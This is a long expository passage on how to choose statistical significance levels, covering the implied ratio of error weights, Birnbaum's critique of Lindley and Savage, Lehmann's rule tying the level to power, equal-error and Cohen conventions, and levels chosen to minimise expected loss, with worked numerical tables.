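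That goes a little further than the proof. Different combinations of losses and prior probabilities give the same ω, and someone who has never thought about either can make the same choices. Birnbaum objected that only a behaviourist would treat these people as equivalent on the grounds that their choices are indistinguishable. But the choice between tests depends only on ω, so the other differences between these people do not affect it.

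A point in the square gives a test's error rates whatever the sample size, so the same lines apply to every study of the same two hypotheses. Savage called their slope a rate of exchange between α and β. In a 1959 lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), he accepted that the choice among error rates is subjective, but held that the theory of subjective probability shows such judgements to be "far less arbitrary or free" than they had seemed.

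The exchange rate can differ from one question to another. *On becoming a Bayesian* (Greenhouse, 2012) reprints a February 1962 letter in which Savage explained this to the medical statistician Jerome Cornfield. Savage imagined three people who each get ten answers out of ten right: a woman who claims she can taste how her tea was made, a professor of music telling pages of Mozart from pages of Haydn, and a drunk calling coin tosses. In each case, guessing would do as well about once in a thousand attempts. Savage wrote that the woman's success would open his mind, that the professor's would leave no practical doubt, and that the drunk had just been lucky. The significance level is the same in all three cases, but Savage's prior probabilities are very different.

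### What a 5% level implies in the running example

A researcher with a given ω does best where a study's attainable curve touches the lowest of the parallel lines. The curve and the line have the same slope at that point. The curve's slope is minus the likelihood ratio at the cut-off, so this researcher should reject whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds ω. We can also work backwards from the level someone chose to the one value of ω for which it would have been the best choice.

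| Level | Implied ω with 10 measurements | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6 | 12.1 | 0.0012 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.000013 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.0000011 |

If the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, a researcher who uses a 5% significance level with 10 measurements treats a false positive as about 3.5 times as serious as a false negative. With 100 measurements, the same level treats a false negative as some 77,000 times as serious as a false positive. If the two errors were instead equally serious, using 5% with 100 measurements would imply that the alternative was some 77,000 times as probable as the null hypothesis before the study, and there would seem to be little reason to run the test.

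A researcher who keeps to the 5% level with 100 measurements accepts many false positives to avoid a few false negatives. Raising the cut-off for the average from −0.51 to 0.02 would reduce the number of false positives from 500 to about 3 in every 10,000 studies with a true null hypothesis. It would add fewer than six false negatives in every 10,000 studies with a true alternative. Few people would refuse that exchange if they saw it in these terms, which suggests that most users of the 5% level have never considered it.

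### Auditing someone else's design

Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, gives a general formula for the implied weight: the density of the test statistic at the cut-off under the alternative, divided by its density there under the null hypothesis. For normal measurements, an auditor needs only the level and the power. Let z_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and z_β the value that it exceeds with probability β. The cut-off lies z_α standard errors above the null mean and z_β standard errors below the alternative mean, so

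ω = φ(z_β)/φ(z_α) = exp((z_α² − z_β²)/2).

| One-sided level | Implied ω at 80% power | At 90% power | At 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| 2.5% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Under Cohen's convention of a 5% level and 80% power, a one-sided test implies that the planners give a false positive 2.7 times the weight of a false negative. This weight, ω, differs from the ratio of β to α, which is four, because the ratio compares how often the errors occur, while ω compares what the planners would gain and lose by moving the cut-off slightly.

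Grieve's main example is a planned trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome. Each group has 64 patients, the difference to detect is 4 points on a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 8, and the one-sided level is 2.5%. The signal size is 2.83, the power is about 81% and the implied ω is 4.7. If the planners think the drug is as likely to work as not, they are treating a false positive as 4.7 times as harmful as a false negative. If they say it is ten times as harmful, the level suits them only if they gave the drug about a 68% chance of working, and an auditor can ask whether they did.

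If the planners had been able to afford 128 patients per group and had kept the level at 2.5%, the implied ω would have fallen to 0.85, so a false negative would weigh slightly more than a false positive. The auditor would then ask whether anything besides the number of patients had changed to justify the lower ω. Promising earlier results could justify it, because they lower the prior probability of the null hypothesis, and they might also have prompted the larger trial. If the planners kept 2.5% only because it is customary, they did not choose the level for this trial.

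The implied ω depends on the alternative. With 20 measurements in the running example, a level of 5% implies an ω of 1.6 if the alternative is a mean of 1, but 3.8 if it is a mean of 0. An auditor should therefore use the effect that would matter in practice, even if the planners calculated power for a larger one to keep the sample small. If a trial has a two-sided level of 5% but only a result in the drug's favour would lead to its use, the auditor should enter 2.5%.

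### Birnbaum's distinction between acting and reporting

Birnbaum accepted that the Lindley-Savage argument applies to decisions in the ordinary sense, such as a lamp manufacturer's decision whether to sell a batch. In his example, the manufacturer tests 25 lamps and sells the batch if fewer than three are defective. The null hypothesis is that the batch is good, with 4% of its lamps defective, and the alternative is that it is bad, with 10% defective. "Reject" here means keeping the batch off the market, which Birnbaum called the behavioural interpretation of a test. The rule withholds about 8% of good batches and sells about 54% of bad ones. Three defective lamps are 3.8 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one, and two are 1.4 times as probable, so the rule is the best one for any ω between 1.4 and 3.8.

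Unlike the manufacturer, who decides to take an action, a geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked reports that the data give strong but limited support to the view that the genes lie on the same chromosome. Colleagues understand that later work may overturn this view. Birnbaum called this reading of a rejection the evidential interpretation.

On the evidential interpretation, a rejection means little unless the reader knows the test's error rates. Birnbaum took a rejection from a test with rates of (0.06, 0.08) as strong evidence for the alternative, one from a test with (0.01, 0.2) as very strong, and one from a test with (0, 0.2) as conclusive, because the outcome would have been impossible under the null hypothesis. A rejection from a test with (0.5, 0.5) gives no more evidence than a coin toss. His underlying idea, which he named the confidence concept, is that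 a method should seldom produce strong evidence for the alternative when the null hypothesis is true, and should do so much more often when the alternative is true. He thought most scientists used tests this way, although nobody had built a precise theory of it.

Birnbaum's counterexample to the Lindley-Savage argument comes from mapping genes. Researchers have strong but not conclusive evidence for the positions of all but one of the genes that control an immune reaction, and a new study will investigate whether the last one lies on chromosome 1 or 2. Birnbaum would be indifferent between a test with error probabilities (0.1, 0) and one with (0, 0.1), but would prefer a test with (0.05, 0.05) to both. His reason is easier to see from the likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each verdict is under one hypothesis than under the other.

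| Test (α, β) | Evidence if the test rejects the null hypothesis | Evidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 19 to 1 for the alternative | 19 to 1 for the null hypothesis |
| (0.1, 0) | 10 to 1 for the alternative | Conclusive for the null hypothesis |
| (0, 0.1) | Conclusive for the alternative | 10 to 1 for the null hypothesis |

The test at (0.05, 0.05) is certain to provide strong evidence one way or the other, so every position on the finished map would have strong evidence behind it. Either of the other tests might settle the matter completely, but might also leave the last gene with evidence that Birnbaum regarded as weak. If every other position were already beyond doubt, he would instead prefer one of the other tests for the chance of a conclusive result.

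Both patterns violate the second assumption. The point (0.05, 0.05) lies halfway between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so under that assumption anyone indifferent between those two should also be indifferent between either of them and (0.05, 0.05). The assumption treats a single test at (0.05, 0.05) as equivalent to tossing a coin and running one of the other two, because the error rates are the same. They are equivalent for the lamp manufacturer but not for the geneticist, who knows how the coin landed and would report a rejection as coming from the test at (0.1, 0) or the one at (0, 0.1), never from a test at (0.05, 0.05). Birnbaum showed that overlooking this difference implies that (0.05, 0.05) is better than itself. His preferences avoid the contradiction because the two error rates do not fully describe the evidence that the coin-toss procedure provides.

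Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, thought Birnbaum's counterexample correct but unsurprising, because Lindley and Savage had addressed people who take the strength of a result to depend only on α and β, while Birnbaum also used the fact of which test the coin selected. Smith described Lindley and Savage's argument as a "missionary effort" by Savage to show the followers of Neyman and Pearson that they already agreed with him. He noted that the case for Bayesian decision theory itself rests on other foundations.

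### How much the reply protects

Birnbaum's two preferences should be treated differently. The wish to gamble on a conclusive result needs no special notion of evidence, because a geneticist who minimises expected loss can have it too. Suppose the two chromosomes are equally probable, a wrong entry on the map has a loss of 1, and leaving the position blank has a loss of 0.07. After the test at (0.05, 0.05), the geneticist always makes an entry, and the expected loss is 0.05. After the test at (0.1, 0), the geneticist leaves a blank if the test rejects, which happens 55% of the time, and otherwise makes an entry that is certainly right, so the expected loss is only 0.039. The indifference lines are straight when there are only two possible actions, but a third can bend them.

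The preference for guaranteed strong evidence is harder to defend. A colleague could toss the coin in secret, run whichever test it selected, and report only the verdict. The geneticist would then have a test at (0.05, 0.05). Preferring this to both of the other tests means preferring not to know which one the colleague ran, even though the geneticist would be free to ignore that information. Someone who wants every entry on a map to meet a uniform standard might have this preference without contradiction, but no set of losses from wrong or missing entries would produce it.

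Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, granted that reporting evidence differs from making decisions and asked what still supported ordinary testing. Lindley and Savage had worked within Neyman and Pearson's own framework. If that framework does not fit scientific research, both Lindley and Savage's argument and the Neyman-Pearson justification of the tests lose their force there.

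Pratt also doubted that small error rates indicate strong evidence. Birnbaum's first example, a rejection with error rates of (0.06, 0.08), could come from a measurement of 1.555 when the null mean is 0, the alternative mean is 2.96 and the standard deviation is 1. That measurement is only 1.25 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The running example has the same problem. An average just significant at 5% favours the alternative only slightly with 20 measurements, and strongly favours the null hypothesis with 100.

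ω is both an exchange rate and the likelihood ratio of the weakest result that leads to rejection, so it matters even to someone who is interpreting evidence and has no losses to weigh. Birnbaum's reply is therefore little help to someone who uses 5% at every sample size and reports only whether the result was significant. Researchers who report the average and its standard error avoid this problem, but then they don't need a significance level.

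The evidential interpretation also gives no basis for choosing among the best tests. Birnbaum gave the example of a study in which the best tests include (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). He conceded that neither the confidence concept nor Neyman-Pearson theory gives a reason to prefer any of them, and that researchers choose between them ad hoc. He suggested combining two tests to allow three verdicts. With 20 measurements in the running example, a researcher could report strong evidence for the alternative if the average is above 0.56, strong evidence for the null hypothesis if it is below −0.56, and neither in between. Each kind of strong report would occur 1% of the time when the other hypothesis is true, and about a quarter of studies would end without a strong report. This is more informative than a single cut-off, but Birnbaum acknowledged that the researcher still has to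 choose the boundaries.

The reply covers research reports that nobody has to act on directly, but not a regulator who approves a drug when a trial is significant, or a company that drops a product when a trial is not. Birnbaum observed that the same linkage study might also help a family decide whether to have another child, and he treated that as a separate, behavioural problem. The boundary is not always so clear. Whether Smith accepted a hypothesis about the buses near his home depended on what he was going to do with it. He normally assumed that they ran every few minutes, but allowed an extra hour when a friend had a plane to catch.

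Egon Pearson agreed with Birnbaum about the history. In notes of April 1974, which Birnbaum quotes, he wrote that in the 1920s and 1930s "my outlook as a practising statistician would have been what you term evidential". The mathematics had led to rules that looked behavioural, and he thought people had since focused on that reading, often "to an absurd extent". In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson (1962) explains that he and Neyman knew prior information and losses were relevant. They left both out of the mathematics because they could so rarely quantify them with confidence, and deliberately left the significance level and the balance of losses to personal judgement. Pearson doubted that he could do better by introspection, since he might give widely different prior probabilities if asked twice.

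Savage admitted that such probabilities are vague, and compared them to the price at which you would sell your car. A researcher may therefore have only a range for ω, but even a wide range can rule out some levels. For example, a researcher who can say only that ω is between 0.1 and 10 should, with 100 measurements, use a level between about 0.01% and 0.14%.

Pearson illustrated his doubts with a story he got from Savage. King Hiero suspects his goldsmiths of adulterating a crown, and Archimedes measures its density. The King first considers a prior distribution that makes cheating four times as probable as honesty, and a rule that would hang the goldsmiths once the odds that they cheated reach ten to one. With four weighings, this rule would hang innocent men less than 1% of the time, but 80% of the time it would miss a degree of adulteration that the King considers highly criminal. He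 distrusts the prior distribution and is unwilling to put values on the outcomes, so he settles for 25 weighings and a cut-off at which both risks are about 1%. He calls these figures somewhat arbitrary but finds them easier to understand and accept.

The King's cut-off lies halfway between pure gold and the adulteration he wants to catch. If lead is the only metal he suspects, a result at that point is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the implied ω is 1. If he had kept his first opinion that cheating was four times as probable as honesty, this cut-off would have meant that he counted hanging an innocent man as four times as bad as letting a guilty one go. If he thought that ratio too low, he would have had a reason to raise the cut-off, which he could not have seen from the two error risks of 1% alone.

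## Rules that tie the level to the power of the test

Pearson's King Hiero would not put numbers on his prior beliefs or on the outcomes, but he chose a test by asking for equal risks of the two types of error. Several statisticians have proposed similar rules, which fix a relation between α and β without requiring the researcher to state prior probabilities. Erich Lehmann's rule is the simplest to apply across different studies, and it includes most of the others as special cases.

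### Lehmann's rule

Lehmann (1958), in *Significance Level and Power*, complained that the textbook procedure controls the false positive rate but leaves the power "to the mercy of the experiment". He thought it more natural to consider what power an experiment can achieve before choosing the significance level, and added that the suggestion was not new.

Lehmann argued that the usual defence of a fixed level fails in large samples. The defence is that a false positive is the more serious error, so a researcher should limit its probability first and then make β as small as possible. But with enough data, β at the 5% level falls far below 5%, and the test is then much more likely to make the supposedly worse error than the milder one. A defender could answer that 5% is only a ceiling on the risk of a false positive and implies nothing about the relative importance of the two errors. But a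 researcher who minds false positives more than false negatives, and whose test has high power, would want a level well below 5%, whereas fixed-level testing keeps it at 5% however large the sample.

On a plot with α along the bottom and β up the side, a fixed level is a vertical line, and the test lies where this line crosses the study's attainable curve. Lehmann replaced the vertical line with one that rises from the origin. The simplest choice is a straight line,

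β = kα,

where the researcher picks k once and uses it in every study. The attainable curve falls from left to right and the line rises, so they cross exactly once. To find the crossing, the researcher tries different levels until β is k times α. More data brings the crossing closer to the origin, so both error rates fall together.

The rule also limits α. Since α + β never exceeds 1 on the attainable curve, substituting kα for β gives (k + 1)α ≤ 1, so α is at most 1/(k + 1). Lehmann took k = 9 as his example, which limits α to 10%. The first two columns below are his, and the third gives the approximate number of measurements needed to produce each pair in the running example.

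| α | Power when β = 9α | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 0.955 | 41 |

With k = 9, the customary 5% level suits only a weak study with a 55% chance of detecting the alternative, and a study with 91% power should use 1%. With 100 measurements, the rule gives an α of 0.014% and a β of 0.12%. Lehmann hoped that researchers would collect enough data to stay out of the top rows.

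He did not say how to choose k, but he mentioned one case in which its meaning is clear. Suppose a false positive costs £9,000 and a false negative £1,000. With 20 measurements and an α of 5%, the expected loss is £450 if the null hypothesis is true and £91 if the alternative is true. Lowering α reduces the first figure and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at £178 each, with an α of 2.0% and a β of 17.8%. This is the minimax test, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss. It always satisfies β = kα, where k is the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative.

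Lehmann pointed out that this was not his reason for proposing the rule. He did not claim that it was logically convincing or right for every occasion. He thought only the Bayesian solution was, and only for someone who knows enough about the losses and prior probabilities. Everyone else, in his view, needs a rule of thumb. Researchers already had one, which was to use 5% or 1% depending on how seriously they took a false positive. He offered β = kα as one that would often be more reasonable.

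A researcher who has the data in hand can apply such a rule without solving for the level. *Critical Power Function and Decision Making*, a 1974 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, proposes this in general terms, with the decision reached from a critical significance level and power. To apply Lehmann's rule this way, the researcher treats the p-value as if it were the level and calculates β for a test at that level. If β is more than k times the p-value, the result lies beyond Lehmann's cut-off and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

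For example, an average of 0.5 from 20 measurements has a p-value of 0.013. A test at that level has a β of 0.23, about 18 times the p-value, so with k = 9 the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. An average of −0.5 from 100 measurements has a p-value of 0.048, but β at that level is about 0.0000003, so the researcher does not reject. In both cases β is calculated for the alternative stated in advance, a mean of 1. Using the observed average as the alternative would defeat the purpose, because β at the p-value would then be one half whatever the result.

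### When the power depends on something unknown

Much of Lehmann's paper concerns tests in which the data also depend on a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity the researcher is not asking about. Suppose two factories work the same hours and an inspector counts the accidents at each. The null hypothesis is that the factories have the same accident rate, and the alternative is that the second factory's rate is three times the first's. The overall accident rate is a nuisance parameter. If accidents are rare, the inspector will see few of them and the test will have little power.

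The standard theory requires α to be the same whatever the value of the nuisance parameter. Lehmann noted that this conflicts with balancing the two errors, because β varies with the nuisance parameter and α would have to vary with it. He solved this by applying the rule after seeing the total number of accidents. Given the total, each accident has a one in two chance of having happened at the second factory under the null hypothesis and a three in four chance under the alternative, whatever the overall accident rate.

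With 10 accidents and k = 9, the inspector should reject if 8 or more were at the second factory, which gives an α of 5.5% and a β of 47%. With 40 accidents, the rule gives an α of about 1.5% and a β of about 13%, with a random draw deciding whether to reject when the count is exactly 27. The ceiling of 1/(k + 1) on α holds for every total, so it also holds for the overall false positive rate. Lehmann added that the power calculated this way is the best unbiased estimate of the test's actual power, which the inspector cannot know.

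In a problem like this, the inspector can guarantee good power only by observing until enough accidents have occurred. Even a long period chosen in advance might include too few, because the accident rate might be lower than expected. This is why Lehmann thought that tests with nuisance parameters often call for sequential experiments, in which the stopping point depends on the data.

### Equal error rates

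In 1960 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed an "equal-probability" test, which sets α equal to β. This is Lehmann's rule with k = 1. In the running example it puts the cut-off at an average of 0, where both error rates are 14.6% with 10 measurements, 6.8% with 20 and 0.043% with 100. Arrow's α is therefore almost three times the customary 5% in the smallest study and less than a hundredth of 5% in the largest.

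Kim (2016), in *How to Choose the Level of Significance*, recommends that business students set the two error rates equal when the errors are equally costly. The example tests a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Measurements | β at a fixed 5% level | α and β when equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
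| 300 | 0.004 | 0.015 |

In every row, the sum of the two error rates is lower when the rates are equal. With 10 measurements it falls from 0.85 to 0.70, but the researcher has to accept a 35% risk of a false positive. Statisticians have suggested similarly high levels before. Kim quotes B. J. Winer, who wrote in 1962 that levels of 0.3 and 0.2 may be more appropriate than 0.05 and 0.01 when power is low and the two errors matter about equally. The survey statistician Leslie Kish had given similar advice in 1959.

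Whether to follow this advice depends on how the rejection will be used. Someone who must choose between two actions, with no reason to favour either, loses least by acting on whichever hypothesis the data support more, however slightly. But a journal reader who sees "rejected" will assume the evidence was strong. In Kim's smallest study, a result just above the cut-off is hardly more probable under the alternative than under the null hypothesis, so a researcher using such a level would have to state it prominently.

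Grieve treats Arrow's test as the case of equal weights, ω = 1. This holds for the normal example because the two bell curves are mirror images of each other, but it does not hold in general. Suppose an engineer tests a single component whose lifetime follows an exponential distribution, which has a constant risk of failure and a long right tail. The average lifetime is one year under the null hypothesis and five years under the alternative. Rejecting the null if the component lasts more than 1.41 years makes both error rates 24.5%. The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is only 0.62, so the test is the best one for an ω of 0.62. The best test for an ω of 1 has a cut-off of 2.01 years, which gives an α of 13.4% and a β of 33.1%. These rates are unequal, but their sum is 46.5%, compared with 49% for the first test.

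### Cohen's four to one

Cohen's convention of 80% power, which makes β four times α at the 5% level, applies the same kind of reasoning to planning a study. In *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, Cohen (1988) justifies the ratio by judging false positives to be "of the order of four times as serious" as false negatives. He writes that a behavioural scientist cannot put a price on each error, as a quality control engineer can, but can judge subjectively how serious each one is.

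Cohen thus treats the ratio of the error rates as the inverse of the ratio of their seriousness. If a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative and a quarter as likely, the two expected losses are equal, as they are in the minimax test. Equalising the losses does not necessarily minimise their total. If a planner thinks the hypotheses equally probable and a false positive four times as serious, ω is 4. For a one-sided test with a 5% level and 80% power, the total is then minimised by lowering the level to 3.6%, which reduces the power to 75%. The difference is small, and Cohen was speaking only of orders of magnitude.

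The same reading gives strange results for studies that depart from the convention. With the average power of 48% that Cohen found in the 1960 journal volume he surveyed, β was more than ten times α. Psychologists that year probably did not think false positives were ten times as serious as false negatives. They had not collected enough data for the level they were using. Under Lehmann's rule with k = 4, they would have raised the level, whereas Cohen advised finding more participants.

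Some of Cohen's worked examples depart from the convention. In one, an imagined investigator studying a hormonal factor in schizophrenia has plenty of patients and wants to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The investigator sets both α and β at 5%, which requires 651 people in each group, compared with 393 for 80% power. In another, an educational psychologist comparing two ways of teaching reading accepts a β of 25% with an α of 5%.

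A Type II error can also be more serious than a Type I error. Kim describes a doctor choosing between two pregnancy tests, with "not pregnant" as the null hypothesis. Test A has Cohen's error rates, a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a pregnancy. Test B has these rates swapped. A doctor who thinks that a missed pregnancy endangers mother and baby should choose Test B, so a suitable k would be below 1.

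### How the ratio rules compare with a weighted sum

A researcher who minimises ωα + β does not keep β/α constant, but in large studies the ratio settles down close to ω. At this researcher's cut-off, the density under the alternative is ω times the density under the null hypothesis. The error rates are the areas in the tails that begin there. When a tail begins x standard errors from the mean and x is large, its area is roughly its height at that point divided by x. The cut-off is z standard errors above the null mean and θ − z below the alternative mean, so

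β/α ≈ ω × z/(θ − z).

When θ is large, the cut-off is nearly halfway between the means, so z/(θ − z) is close to 1 and β/α is close to ω. In this limit, Lehmann's rule with k = ω gives the same test as minimizing the weighted sum. When θ is small and ω is above 1, the cut-off must be much nearer the alternative mean for the likelihood ratio to reach ω. The approximation then breaks down, and β/α rises well above ω.

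| Measurements | α and β with β = 9α | α and β minimising 9α + β | β/α in the weighted-sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 and 0.36 | 0.018 and 0.50 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.020 and 0.18 | 0.013 and 0.23 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.00014 and 0.0012 | 0.00012 and 0.0013 | 11 |

If the researcher's true ω is 9, using Lehmann's rule instead of the weighted sum raises the expected loss by about 10% with 10 measurements, 4% with 20 and less than half a per cent with 100. The fixed 5% level raises it by 17% with 10 measurements and 58% with 20, and makes it about 180 times as large with 100. Lehmann's rule matches the weighted sum more closely when ω is nearer to 1. Pericchi and Pereira used the weights implied by the original design for 20 measurements, where ω is about 1.6, and found that α/β rose only from 0.55 to 0.61 as the sample grew to 100.

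Lehmann's rule can work badly in very weak studies. With no data at all and k = 9, a researcher following it rejects at random one time in ten. This is a bad policy for someone whose ω is 9, because it makes 9α + β equal to 1.8, while never rejecting makes it 1. More generally, when β = kα and ω = k, the sum is 2β, so the rule does worse than never rejecting whenever the power is below 50%. In the running example this happens with five measurements or fewer. The random rejections make sense under the minimax reading because they lower the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.9, although they raise the loss under a true null hypothesis from 0 to 0.9.

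Lehmann's rule is therefore not coherent, because no single ω justifies its choices at every sample size. With k = 9, the implied ω is 4.3 with 10 measurements, 5.4 with 20 and 7.7 with 100. For a researcher who thinks a false positive is nine times as serious as a false negative, these values correspond to prior probabilities for the null hypothesis of 33%, 38% and 46%. The prior probability should not depend on how many measurements the researcher plans to take.

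The inconsistency has little practical effect in studies of reasonable size. Suppose one study has 10 measurements and another has 20. If both use 5%, moving some of the α from the larger study to the smaller can lower the average β by about 0.7 percentage points. If both follow Lehmann's rule with k = 9, the best reallocation lowers it by only 0.07 points. Someone who can state a ratio of losses but is unwilling to state a prior probability therefore loses little by using the rule, provided the study has a fair chance of detecting the alternative. The rule is unnecessary for anyone willing to call the two hypotheses about equally probable, because they can get ω from the same ratio of losses.

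### Good's adjustment for sample size

I. J. Good's method requires smaller p-values from larger samples, without using the power or a ratio of errors. He multiplied the p-value from a sample of n observations by √(n/100), capped the result at one half, and called it a standardised p-value. This is roughly the p-value that the same strength of evidence would have produced in a sample of 100. With 10,000 observations the multiplier is 10, so a researcher who wants a standardised value of 5% needs an ordinary p-value of 0.5%.

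The square root in Good's adjustment matches Lindley's paradox, where a result with a given p-value favours the null hypothesis by a factor that grows with √n. In Lindley's example, a just-significant result leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of 85% after 10,000 measurements and 95% after 100,000. With Good's adjustment, a just-significant result leaves it with a probability of 44% and 46%, respectively.

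The adjustment does much less for a test against one stated alternative. In the running example, it gives a level of 16% with 10 measurements, 11% with 20 and 5% with 100. With 100 measurements it therefore leaves the ordinary 5% test unchanged, whereas Arrow's rule would use 0.04% and Lehmann's, with k = 9, 0.014%. The best level falls far faster here because each new measurement makes the two means easier to tell apart. Pericchi and Pereira note that the level should fall much more slowly with sample size in more complex tests than in this one. Good's multiplier is a reasonable correction for a reader who knows only the p-value and sample size of a test of an exact value. A researcher who has named the effect that matters can calculate β and should use it instead.

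## Setting the level by minimising expected loss

Someone who is willing to state prior probabilities and losses does not need a rule of thumb such as Lehmann's. The expected loss from a test's errors is proportional to ωα + β, so the researcher can look for the α that makes this sum smallest. Morris DeGroot recommended this in his 1975 textbook, where, as Pericchi and Pereira report, he called it more reasonable than fixing α and then minimising β. The steps are:

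1. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting and use it as the alternative.
2. Divide it by the standard error the study will have, which gives the signal size θ.
3. State how probable the null hypothesis is, and how the loss from a false positive compares with the loss from a false negative.
4. Combine these into the error weight ω.
5. Find the α that minimises ωα + β.
6. Repeat with other defensible inputs and see how far the answer moves.

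The first step is to distinguish an effect that exists from one large enough to matter. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann made this distinction in 1954, when they proposed testing whether a quantity differs materially from its hypothesised value instead of whether it equals that value exactly. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) insist that researchers choose the size of effect that matters before the test and never substitute the effect they observed. They admit that many fields have no agreed figure, and suggest that researchers in those fields calculate the significance level for a small, an intermediate and a large effect and report all three.

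For the third step, the losses depend on what people will do with the result. Lakens, a psychologist, recounts a talk by someone who helped decide which therapies the German healthcare system would cover. One was a cheap eye-movement therapy with weak evidence. The decision makers knew it might well not work, but covered it because it had almost no risks and places such as prisons had no good alternative. A false positive would do little harm, so ω was small. Lakens also cites a cost-benefit analysis of koala populations in which the best α was 1, meaning that conservationists should act as if the population is declining whatever the survey finds.

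### A formula for the best level

With normal measurements the fifth step has an exact solution, which Grieve derived in 2015. As before, let z be the critical value, so that α = Φ(−z) and β = Φ(z − θ). The best cut-off is the point where the likelihood ratio, exp(θz − θ²/2), equals ω, so

θz − θ²/2 = ln(ω), or z = ln(ω)/θ + θ/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting this z gives

α = Φ(−ln(ω)/θ − θ/2) and β = Φ(ln(ω)/θ − θ/2).

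The term θ/2 puts the cut-off midway between the two hypothesised values, and ln(ω)/θ moves it towards the alternative if ω is above 1 and towards the null value if ω is below 1. In a two-sided test both tails add to α, so the researcher doubles ω in the formula and then doubles the resulting α, which gives a close approximation.

In the restless legs trial with 64 patients per group, θ is 2.83. If the planners choose an ω of 3, the best level is Φ(−0.39 − 1.41), or 0.036, with a β of 0.153. The usual one-sided level of 2.5% has a β of 0.193. Moving to 3.6% reduces 3α + β by only 3%, from 0.268 to 0.260, so planners with these weights would lose little by keeping the usual level.

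The same formula can set the sample size. Grieve divides ωα + β by ω + 1 to get a weighted average of the two error rates. With 64 patients per group, the average is 0.065. Lowering it to 0.05 requires a θ of 3.11, which means 78 patients per group. The best α and β are then 0.028 and 0.113.

How demanding a target of 0.05 is depends on ω, however. A planner who runs no trial and never rejects has an α of 0 and a β of 1, so the weighted average is 1/(ω + 1). This is 0.25 when ω is 3 but 0.05 when ω is 19, so in the second case the planner meets the target without recruiting anyone. It makes more sense to ask how far a trial reduces the loss below what the planner could achieve with no data, and whether the reduction is worth the cost. Das (1994), in *Decision Making By Classical Test Procedures Using An Optimal Level Of Significance*, took this approach, choosing the level and sample size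 together to minimise the total cost of sampling and wrong decisions.

### Why the best level can rise before it falls

In the running example with an ω of 3, the formula gives an α of 0.058 with 10 measurements, 0.032 with 20 and 0.0002 with 100. The pattern is less familiar for smaller samples.

| Measurements | Reject if the average exceeds | Best α | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | 0.024 | 9% |
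| 2 | 2.47 | 0.051 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.069 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.058 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 99.9% |

A single measurement rarely favours the alternative by 3 to 1. A researcher who requires that much evidence will hardly ever reject, whichever hypothesis is true, so both α and the power are low. α rises with a few more measurements, because results this strong become more common under both hypotheses, and falls with many measurements, because misleading results of this strength become rare.

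To find the peak, note that α is largest when ln(ω)/θ + θ/2 is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

θ = √(2 ln ω).

At this signal size the two terms are equal, so the cut-off equals the alternative value and the power is exactly 50%. When ω is 3, the best α peaks at a θ of 1.48, or about five measurements. When ω is 1 or less, the best α falls from the start.

When ω is above 1, the α that minimises expected loss falls as the sample grows only beyond the peak. Statisticians often state that α should always fall, and Grieve's 2015 article, for example, describes the criterion for rejection as becoming ever more stringent. This advice is sound for a well-planned study, because the exception covers studies with less than 50% power, which few people would choose to run. But it can mislead someone stuck with a very small sample into concluding that a very lenient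 level must be appropriate.

The best α has a maximum of Φ(−√(2 ln ω)), which is 6.9% for an ω of 3, 5% for an ω of 3.9 and 1.8% for an ω of 9. Anyone who weights false positives more than 3.9 times as heavily as false negatives therefore has no reason to use a one-sided 5% level in a test of this kind, whatever the study's size.

### How far the inputs move the answer

The sixth step matters because the best α can change a lot. The table below gives it for 20 measurements in the running example. The effect is the distance between the null mean of −1 and the alternative mean.

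| Error weight (ω) | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 | Effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The level ranges from 0.3% to 23%. People who argue over whether ω should be 1 or 3 may be overlooking a larger disagreement about which effect would matter.

A wrong ω changes the expected loss much less than it changes the level. If the right ω is 3, using 1 or 9 instead raises 3α + β by between 16% and 24% at all three sample sizes. Using the 5% level raises it by less than 1% with 10 measurements and by 7% with 20, but makes it about 100 times as large with 100 measurements. So 5% can easily be better than a careless attempt at the best level in a small study, but even a rough guess at ω is far better than 5% in a large one.

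Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, modelled a whole research area and reached a similar conclusion about psychology. They found that the best level depends on many features of the area, and that 5% is close to optimal in some realistic settings.

### From a textbook to software

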